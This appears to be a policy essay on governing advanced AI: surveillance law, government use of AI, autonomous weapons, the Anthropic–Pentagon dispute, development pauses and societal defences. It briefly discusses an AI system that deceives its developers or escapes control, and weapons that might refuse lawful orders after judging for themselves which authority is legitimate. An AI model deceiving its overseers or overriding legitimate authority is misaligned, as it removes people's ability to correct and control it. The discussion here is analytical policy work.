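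Email may be the better comparison. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit required a warrant for the contents of emails stored by a provider. Conversations with an AI can also be sensitive, such as when a user discusses an illness. The government could argue that an email company only carries messages to other people, while an AI company's own product reads and answers them, but that is a weak reason to give these conversations less protection than email.

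A private company's search can also become the government's search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed but did not require private railways to give workers certain drug tests. The Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment because the government had removed legal obstacles to the tests and made clear that it wanted them and their results, though the Court then upheld the tests as reasonable. A law ordering developers to scan every conversation would very probably make those scans government searches, and judges might then exclude the evidence from trials. Congress avoided this problem in its law on child abuse images, which requires companies to report the images they find but does not require them to look.

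It also matters whether a person at the company has read the material. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four email attachments to known abuse images, and Google reported them without anyone opening them. The Ninth Circuit held that the police needed a warrant to open the attachments, though other appeals courts have disagreed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, argued in such cases that nobody had shown how accurate Google's matching was. Inferring a user's intentions with a classifier is far less reliable than matching a known image. Human review before a report therefore protects users from false accusations and can also protect the prosecution's case.

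European law covers much of what the Fourth Amendment leaves out. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a private company must have a legal basis for handling personal data, collect no more than it needs and keep it no longer than necessary. Facial data used to identify someone gets extra protection, and people can usually demand human review of an automated decision that seriously affects them. A developer can still screen for misuse and report threats, but it must be able to justify each step.

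### How much monitoring is worth having?

The case for monitoring is that a very small number of users could do enormous harm. If each wrongful block in the earlier example costs a user a dollar's worth of time, the classifier costs users about $36 million a year. It would be worth that cost if it eliminated a 1% yearly chance of an attack causing $5 billion in damage, an expected loss of $50 million a year. Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that Britain's inquiry into the 2024 Southport murders heard of more than 30 cases in which AI had assisted people involved in mass-casualty attacks, with over 70 deaths in total. But an attacker's use of AI does not show that the attack would have failed without it.

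This calculation supports automated screening, which can work without anyone reading or storing harmless requests. Storing everyone's conversations and checking everyone's passport must each prevent enough additional harm to outweigh their drawbacks. The most capable criminals can avoid both by running an open-weight model on their own computers. Monitoring is more likely to catch impulsive or careless people, some of whom are still very dangerous.

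EFF has long opposed making people show identification to use websites, because it ends anonymity, excludes people without documents and creates a store of data that thieves could steal. EPIC argues more generally that companies should collect only the data they need for the service a person has requested. These objections are especially strong for chatbots, because people consult them about illnesses, marriages and legal trouble, and might not ask if they think the police may read the conversation.

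A law requiring every user to show identification would also raise a First Amendment problem, since in *Lamont* the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made people come forward to receive disfavoured mail. But in 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages, so an identification law for AI users would not necessarily fail.

The least intrusive design that would still be useful would require identity checks only for abilities that are dangerous if misused, as Anthropic and OpenAI largely do for security work. A professional body could confirm that someone is a qualified tester, so that the tester wouldn't have to show the developer a passport. The developer could delete a flagged conversation as soon as a reviewer cleared it, and keep only confirmed cases of misuse for longer. These changes would barely weaken the screening, although reviewers might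 miss a pattern that emerged over several months.

An independent auditor could check a random sample of blocks, bans and referrals to the police and publish the error rates, including any differences between languages or countries. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and an update every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. The most useful figures would be how many referrals led the police to a real danger and how many led them to someone harmless.

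Both companies let users appeal against bans, but people can't contest a police report they don't know about. Telling them immediately could endanger a victim or an investigation. American wiretap law generally requires notice within 90 days after the surveillance ends, unless a judge postpones it. A similar rule for chatbot reports would let a wrongly accused user correct the record and give developers a reason to be careful about whom they report.

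## What limits on the government's own use of AI should accompany new powers?

An AI company that monitors its users can ban them, but a government can also arrest or use force against them. The agencies that would test, block or shut down frontier models belong to a government that also wants to use those models. Amodei fears that officials could use powerful AI for surveillance or force while bypassing the courts and legislatures meant to restrain them.

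Until now, repression has needed many willing people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff in a country of 16 million. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Suppose an unlawful operation needs 100 people, and each has an independent 2% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If AI does most of the work and the operation needs only five people, the chance falls to about 10%. Real people influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but a smaller team leaves fewer people to object.

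### Autonomous weapons

American soldiers must refuse a plainly unlawful order, such as one to fire on peaceful protesters. No statute requires an equivalent safeguard in a weapon that selects its own targets. The main rule is a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports that the Pentagon aims to create an Autonomous Warfare Command by next October, although support in Congress looks uncertain.

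Amodei wants autonomous weapons, and especially the systems that coordinate them, to be subject to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. A court or legal review panel could hold an off switch, or developers could train the system to seek out and obey legitimate authority. Today a judge who forbids an operation depends on officials to comply. With an off switch, the judge could stop the weapons even if officials ignored the ruling.

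The strongest objection to a court-held switch that can disarm a country's drones is that an enemy would try to capture it. A weapon trained to decide for itself which authority is legitimate might refuse a lawful order or obey a forged one. A court-held switch makes most sense for weapons kept in the United States, where a pause is less likely to lose a battle.

Amodei would also ban fully autonomous weapons inside the country, including in police work. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally stops the armed forces from enforcing domestic law, but the Insurrection Act gives the president a broad exception. The 1878 law also doesn't cover police officers, federal immigration agents or National Guard troops under a governor's command.

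A complete ban on autonomous weapons could leave a stadium or power station defenceless against a drone attack too fast for a person to approve each shot. Congress could solve most of that problem by allowing autonomous systems to shoot down drones and missiles but never to attack people. Police would lose little they can do now. The rule would not have stopped Dallas officers from killing a gunman in 2016 with a bomb carried by a robot, because a person was controlling the robot.

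### What the government can buy

Under *Carpenter*, police generally need a warrant to demand months of location records from a phone company. But agencies can buy similar records from data brokers, which collect and resell information from apps, shops and advertisers. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought phone-location data and did not believe *Carpenter* required a warrant to do so.

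Suppose an agency buys two files about a city with a million phones. One shows where each phone has been, without names. The other comes from a shop loyalty scheme and lists named customers' purchases, with times and places. To find a customer's phone, software looks for one that was in the right shop at the time of each purchase. If about one phone in 1,000 would match any single purchase by chance, the expected number of wrong phones that match three purchases is:

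1,000,000 × (1/1,000)³ = 0.001

Neighbours tend to use the same shops, so in practice the software would need more purchases to find a match. Once it finds one, though, the agency can link a name to a year of movements without a judge's approval. It may learn that the customer spends Thursday evenings at a hall where Alcoholics Anonymous meets, has twice visited a union organiser's home and recently began buying prenatal vitamins.

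An analyst could already do this for one suspect. At one working day per person, profiling the whole city would occupy more than 4,000 analysts for a year. That expense protected people even where the law did not, and AI could remove most of the expense.

The simplest rule would make agencies get a warrant to buy any records they would need a warrant to demand. The best objection is that this would handicap only American investigators, since advertisers and foreign spies could still buy the same records. But advertisers cannot arrest people, and Congress could also restrict sales to foreign buyers. An emergency exception would cover cases such as kidnappings.

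The House passed a bill in 2024 to close much of this gap, but the Senate never voted on it. Representative Thomas Massie's Surveillance Accountability Act would require probable cause before federal law enforcement could access Americans' private digital data. It has been in the House Judiciary Committee since April 23, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*

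### Section 702

The same dispute has complicated the renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The collection includes messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, and agencies can later search it for a particular American.

In April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew Section 702 until 2029, with tighter checks on FBI searches, but in June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill. The House then failed to pass a short extension, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported, and the law expired on June 12. Existing court orders let collection continue until March 17, 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* notes that the director of national intelligence has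 seen no substantial decline in the number of foreign communications collected but worries that internet companies will stop complying.

Senator Mark Warner wants to attach the renewal to a larger bill this year. The obvious candidate is the annual defence bill, which was still in final negotiations in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. More than two dozen groups object that attaching the renewal would prevent a separate vote on requiring warrants for searches about Americans. In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, they also ask Congress to close the data-broker gap, because AI makes it easier to analyse Americans' data in bulk.

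FBI Director Kash Patel says that more than 99% of the bureau's searches follow the rules. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* counters that a still-undisclosed FISA Court ruling reportedly criticised agencies for using filtering tools to look up Americans without logging the searches. If so, the 99% figure leaves out some of the most important searches. An AI agent could make thousands of such lookups while answering one question, so a renewed law should require agencies to log each of them. Collection is secure until March, so Congress has time to debate this properly.

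### Comparable AI for the other side

Suppose a tax agency uses an advanced model to examine ten years of a restaurant's invoices in an afternoon, then sends the owner 400 questions to answer within 30 days. An accountant who can answer ten a day will finish only 300 by the deadline. The Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants a right to a lawyer, but people facing a tax penalty, deportation or the loss of a licence generally have no right to one at public expense, and no general rule entitles them to AI as good as the government's.

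Amodei proposes that anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as any the government may use in that action. Congress could add this to the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. Anthropic would probably gain customers from this, but the proposal does not depend on its models.

This right could conflict with safety rules that restrict dangerous models. A suspected hacker should not get an advanced hacking model merely because prosecutors have one. Instead, a vetted defence expert could use the model in a secure room, much as lawyers with security clearances handle classified evidence. In ordinary cases, an agency could comply by using only models that are available to the public. The owner would still need to see the records on which the agency relied, because even a capable model can't help rebut evidence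 the owner hasn't seen.

Government testing before release makes the problem more pressing, because officials may have a model weeks before anyone else. Until the public has a comparable model, Congress should let officials use theirs only to test its safety and to repair the flaws the model finds. This limit would not hinder the testing.

### Anthropic's two red lines

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the terms for military use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used its models, so it had to rely on the contract to enforce these limits.

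That autumn the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. On February 24, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without restrictions. These threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

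Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company, even on unrelated work. In early March, Hegseth formally designated the company under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
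|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct at issue | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious changes or other manipulation |
| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation | No causal link to Anthropic's advocacy |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
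| Result | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, September 25, by two votes to one |

Both courts could be right about the law, because the statutes are worded differently, but they drew opposite conclusions about why the Pentagon acted. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. She cited an email from the day after the designation in which Under Secretary Emil Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The Washington majority noted that the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy for AI safety, and concluded that the contract dispute was the real cause.

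The majority in Washington also held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after deployment. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, warned that officials could now designate any contractor that enforces terms they dislike. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* suggests that the ruling could even apply to a software company able to cut off customers who don't pay. Congress probably did not mean to treat such ordinary features as security threats.

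On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it. The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The June export-control order was a separate measure.

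### Who should decide what is allowed?

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but not Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations, and Michael said in a court declaration that the company had suggested officials could call it in real time to request an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a vendor essential to a mission creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Michael added in November that Anthropic's terms were unworkable in a supply chain full of weapons makers (Freedom Bunker, *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). People who like Anthropic's two limits might feel differently if another company refused to support a war that Congress had approved.

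This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it may do, but a poor reason to stop contractors from using Claude in unrelated work. Anthropic's refusal gives the public limited protection because the Pentagon has other suppliers. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

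However, "all lawful uses" may include building the city-wide profiles described above, because the agency bought the data. Officials are right that elected representatives should set the limits, but Congress has not yet set them.

Trump's June 2026 directive on AI in national security leaves this gap open. It promises that agencies will never use AI for "unlawful surveillance" of Americans, which does not rule out intrusive surveillance that is lawful. It also orders a new Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for how they use AI. Agencies must ensure that systems troops depend on cannot be disabled or modified without prior approval. This protects troops if a supplier has a dispute with the government, but Congress would have to make an exception to let a court hold an off switch. Any president can also replace the directive, as Trump replaced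 President Biden's.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a stronger alternative, S. 4656, on June 2. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would forbid the Pentagon from using AI to choose nuclear targets or launch nuclear weapons. It would also generally forbid using AI to track Americans inside the United States, map their contacts, give them threat scores or keep dossiers on them. It would allow exceptions for cybersecurity, consent and specific, credible threats to the military. Every high-risk use would need an identifiable person in charge with the practical ability to stop it.

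The bill would ban most autonomous weapons, but supervised systems could still defend bases and vehicles against incoming attacks. Congress would have to approve any other autonomous weapon individually, along with its missions, and each approval would expire after three years. This is stricter than Amodei's plan, which accepts autonomous weapons against foreign enemies. The military could reasonably object that an enemy may jam the link between a drone and its operator, and only an autonomous drone could then keep fighting.

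The bill's domestic protections are too narrow. They cover the Pentagon, including the National Security Agency, but not the FBI, immigration agents or local police. A separate clause on purchased data applies only when the "primary purpose" is to evade other legal protections, which would be hard to prove. The bill gives people no express right to sue, so enforcement would fall mainly to Congress and the Pentagon itself. It went to the Armed Services Committee and will expire in January unless Congress passes it. Gillibrand could improve it by extending the surveillance limits to every federal agency and requiring independent audits of AI searches.

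### Checks on the companies

If governments cannot safely have sole control of powerful AI, neither can the companies that build it. Amodei accepts this, citing the East India Company and the American Gilded Age as cases in which businesses captured the state or came to resemble one. As a partial answer, he offers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of the board, so in principle they could put safety ahead of profit.

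But Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety commitments, argued in 2024 that this might leave the trust powerless, because Anthropic had not published the details. The trustees also choose their own successors, so the public has no say in the choice. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, at a value of almost $2 trillion, gives many more investors a reason to resist a costly safety decision.

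A board can have formal authority without being able to use it, as OpenAI's did. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, then took him back within five days after investors pressed for his return and most employees threatened to leave. Anthropic's trustees could face similar pressure if they tried to stop a profitable release.

Outside rules are therefore a better check than a company's own constitution. Besides requiring testing and audits, Congress could extend the principle of comparable access to developers. A company that keeps its best model to itself could use it to draft lobbying campaigns or overwhelm a small opponent in court. A law could require developers to disclose such uses and let a judge give the other side in a lawsuit supervised access to the same model.

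## Would slowing development or strengthening defences be a better bargain?

Testing rules, shutdown orders and user checks are meant to manage each model as it arrives, on the assumption that AI will keep progressing quickly. Governments could instead limit how fast or how far companies develop AI, or they could make society harder to harm, so that a dangerous model does less damage whoever built it.

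### The companies ask for a slower pace

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the leading developers work out a way to pause together, because the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Days later OpenAI called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). At the end of July more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including Amodei, signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (quoted in Willison, 2026).

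The calls became more urgent in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". On September 12 Amodei published an essay urging companies and governments to slow down. Sam Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would delay its share offering until 2027 over safety concerns, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

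In a passage quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, Amodei says companies should take adequate time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators should confirm that they have. He says this pacing does not mean halting training. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could reduce the risk substantially. In 2023 he saw little sense in slowing down, because models were then too weak to show how a dangerous one might fail.

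Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company has taken "adequate time". In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic listed its shares, neither of which breaks the September promises. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled mostly covers the months before the essay, so it doesn't settle whether the company has taken adequate time since.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the companies want the government involved. In a prisoner's dilemma, each laboratory does better by racing, whatever its rivals do, although all would be safer if they all slowed down. A private agreement to slow down might also be illegal. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production, and in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) the Supreme Court refused to excuse such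 an agreement on the ground that competition was unsafe. Congress could create an exemption, but it should be narrow because a slowdown could also save the leading companies money and protect them from newcomers.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would not let companies set the pace of AI development. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to back up that promise.

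Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on September 23, would ban building or deploying any system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) takes both definitions from the bill's text. The first covers any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental task. The second covers any system that could devise a way to destroy humanity or strip it of power, and then carry it out.

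The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. People who violated or evaded these rules could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

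A nuclear weapon is much easier to define than superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published before the bill, covered any AI that could "match or exceed" people across a "broad range" of tasks, which arguably described models already on sale. The introduced version is narrower, but a prosecutor would still have to decide which tasks count and whether to compare the model with an average adult or the best expert. Courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. And because a developer may learn what a model can do only after training it, prison is a fair punishment only for someone who knew of the danger or deliberately ignored it.

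The pause has no fixed end date either. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, a dispute in the Senate left it without a director for about 18 months. A similar dispute over the new department could prolong the pause, while a president who disliked it could end it early by declaring a minimal staff sufficient. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion piece, objects that an agency with so much power over AI would invite political abuse. That objection applies most strongly to the charter, the kind of general licence Dean Ball warned about.

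The bill faced long odds in the Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Public opinion may be more favourable. Wiblin cites polling in which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, but people who dislike the pace may not support prison terms or a pause of unknown length.

### What would enforcement need?

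To enforce any limit on development, officials have to know who is training what. They would start by tracking the specialised chips that frontier training needs, because only a few companies make them. A register could record each sale and resale. Officials could also check a chip's rough location by sending it a coded signal and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the sender. This would be enough to show that a chip sold to Texas is not in Shanghai, without revealing which building it is in.

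Developers would then have to report large training runs. One pending Senate bill would make them hand over detailed information about training and model architecture, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day (congress.wiki). Sanders's separate bill on data centres, introduced in March, would require the Energy Department to report on every AI data centre each quarter and give it powers to inspect and subpoena (congress.wiki, 2026).

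Inspectors also need a way to catch false reports. In "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?" (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run, and inspectors repeat randomly chosen pieces of the run to see whether the fingerprints match. If a developer has falsified 5% of the record, inspectors who check 60 pieces have about a 95% chance of catching it (1 − 0.95^60). The method fails for chips that inspectors don't know about.

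China would have to accept similar checks. If American companies paused for two years and a Chinese rival was nine months behind, the rival could lead for more than a year. In June Anthropic made its proposed pause conditional on no competitor taking advantage of it. *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (The Star, 2026) reports that this condition is widely seen as nearly impossible to meet soon. But rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. Missiles are easier to count than computations, though, and both governments wanted the treaty by then. President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, so the United States is also unlikely to sign an agreement for now.

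On November 30 the Prime Minister's Office announced, in "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI", that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but it would not limit training. G20 declarations are not legally binding. But China and the United States are both members, and agreeing on how to report incidents would start to build the trust that inspections require.

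Inspections of data centres would mostly expose business secrets. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court held that safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a business that refuses them, though they can get one without evidence of a crime. A similar rule would suit AI inspections. Data centres also hold hospital records and private messages, so the law should confine inspectors to chip logs, power use and training records, and forbid them to pass anything else to the police.

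The harm to research could be greater. A pause at 10^25 operations would spare most university groups, but it would also stop safety researchers from studying more capable models. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so during a long pause officials might eventually want to restrict those discoveries too. A 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent superintelligence, would limit some AI research as well as large training runs, and most researchers affected by such research limits would never have trained a frontier model.

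### How much surveillance could a dangerous technology justify?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this reasoning much further in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has so far drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb by running a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Somebody among billions of people would have used one, and punishing them afterwards would not have helped.

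Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes, no global authority can solve problems that need every country's cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would choose mass destruction. If a new technology lets individuals kill millions, the remedy may be extremely effective preventive policing. Bostrom's example is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious.

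Bostrom does not recommend building a mass surveillance system now, and accepts that it could serve a tyrant. The economist Bryan Caplan had already argued in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) that a totalitarian world government might last indefinitely and would be a global catastrophe. Surveillance on this scale therefore trades one risk of permanent disaster for another, and nobody knows which is larger.

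The hypothesis is also conditional and does not establish that AI is a black ball. A government that treated the mere possibility as sufficient grounds for surveillance could watch everyone indefinitely. A society with good defences might also survive a technology that would destroy a less prepared one. In "My techno-optimism" (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, argued for speeding up technologies that favour defenders, such as air filtration and secure software.

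For now, governments can monitor frontier AI without putting the public under surveillance. Training a model with 10^27 operations in 90 days would take about 320,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The chips and their cooling would draw about 450 megawatts, as much as more than 300,000 American homes. A site that large is hard to hide, and inspectors can check it without learning what any citizen says or reads.

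At 10^25 operations, the same calculation gives 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, which would fit in an ordinary commercial building. If the computing needed for a given ability fell threefold every year, a run that now needs the larger site would fit in the smaller one in a little over four years. Better chips would shorten that time, and a developer could split the work among several buildings. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would already require monitoring of clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which a small company could own. To keep enforcing the same limit on ability, officials would have to inspect ever smaller businesses and eventually people's homes. Congress should therefore set a minimum site size for inspections and require a new statute to lower it. Once a model's parameters are available for download, monitoring data centres cannot stop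 people from using them.

### What stronger defences involve

Anthropic devotes half of its framework for governments to defences that work wherever a threat comes from. Its biological measures include screening orders for synthetic DNA, because someone building a virus might buy the DNA in pieces from companies that make it. Software compares each order with known dangerous sequences, and staff check the customer if there is a match. Anthropic wants governments to require screening by these companies and by makers of machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

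The check affects only people ordering DNA, and most of them would notice little. But buyers can split an order among suppliers or use AI to disguise a sequence. A team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that screening software missed many toxins redesigned with AI tools. The team and the software's makers then patched the programs, but the patched versions still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

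Early detection helps if screening fails. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in sewage or hospital samples and look for anything that is spreading quickly, even a pathogen nobody has seen before. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found 12 days earlier will have infected a sixteenth as many people. A city's pooled sewage doesn't identify anyone, but samples from a single building come closer to identifying people, so laboratories should discard the human DNA they pick up.

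Protective equipment works before anyone understands the pathogen. Even COVID vaccines, which arrived extraordinarily fast, took about 11 months to reach the American public after scientists published the virus's genome. Anthropic recommends stockpiling reusable respirators for essential workers and cleaning the air in hospitals, schools and transport hubs. At an assumed $40 each, respirators for 50 million workers would cost $2 billion.

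Software needs faster repair more than faster discovery of flaws. AI can find a flaw in minutes, but a programmer still has to fix it and every operator has to install the fix. Anthropic wants the national cybersecurity agency to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported flaws as today, each within seven days, and operators of critical infrastructure to face binding deadlines for installing repairs. But installing updates quickly is also risky. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A power station therefore needs time to test a repair that an office can install overnight.

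Small utilities often have nobody to do this work. Anthropic suggests sending them engineers and setting up shared regional security centres. The engineers would start with basic measures, such as listing the equipment, making overdue repairs and fitting data diodes, which let readings out of a control system but nothing in. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small. If each engineer could look after 25 systems and cost $200,000 a year, the country would need 2,000 engineers, at a total cost of $400 million a year. Anthropic also wants a national reserve of grid and water-control hardware that takes a long time to replace.

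### Resilience instead of restriction?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that governments should rely mainly on resilience rather than on restricting most people's access to powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build models is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so restrictions must become harsher over time to keep working. If they work, a few companies control the technology, and one company's mistake or stolen model affects everyone.

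The 2024 essay "AI safety is not a model property" points out that a model often cannot tell whether a request is harmful. A fraudulent email may contain the same sentences as an ordinary business letter, and only the link or the recipient makes it a crime. The email service and the browser can check the link and the recipient and block the attack, whichever model wrote the text.

Their case is strong for fraud and most hacking, because defenders can repair software as they learn and can usually recover from a failure. It is weaker for biological attacks, because a released pathogen spreads without the attacker's help and can evolve to evade a vaccine or drug. Anthropic, which supports resilience, also warns that stockpiles and surveillance systems take years to build, so nobody can set them up in a crisis. It concedes that plans for resilience against a loss of control are less developed.

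Narayanan and Kapoor also expect society to adopt AI slowly, because organisations take years to change how they work. That is reassuring for employment but a problem for defence. A town's water company has to approve a budget and hire a contractor before it can use an AI tool to find weaknesses in its systems, while a criminal can start using one the same day.

### Comparing the two

| | Slowing or banning development | Biological defences | Cyber defences |
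|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A domestic pause could begin at once; a treaty would probably take years | Respirators in months; detection networks and new drugs in years | Basic repairs in weeks; replacing old systems in years |
| Main cost | Delayed medicines, products and research | Public money | Public money and disruption from faulty updates |
| Reversibility | Officials can lift a pause, but a rival may have moved ahead | High; governments can stop the spending | High, though new deadlines may disrupt services |
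| Burden on liberty | Heavy for developers; heavier for others as inspections spread | Light, mainly for buyers of DNA | Light, mainly for operators |
| Foreign models | None without an agreement or effective export controls | Protects whatever the source | Protects whatever the source |
| Open-weight models | Can prevent new ones but not recall old ones | Protects whatever the source | Protects whatever the source |

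Defences are the better bargain for the dangers they cover. They also protect people from natural outbreaks and ordinary criminals, so they would still be useful if fears about AI proved exaggerated. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $30 trillion, a one-year slowdown $300 billion in lost benefits, and a defence programme $20 billion. The slowdown would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point to break even, while the defences would have to reduce it by only about 0.07 points.

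A slowdown might still achieve that full point, because it could reduce risks that have no good defence yet. Respirators and software repairs would do little against a highly capable AI system that deceives its developers. If outside evaluators found that developers were about to build such a system and could not control it, a short, verified slowdown would be very valuable. Governments would need the chip register and inspection methods beforehand, and could develop both without ordering a pause.

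If companies kept buying chips during a pause, they could make up much of the delayed progress soon after it ended. A year's delay would then achieve little unless developers had learned to control their models better, or hospitals and utilities had used the year to install defences they now lack.
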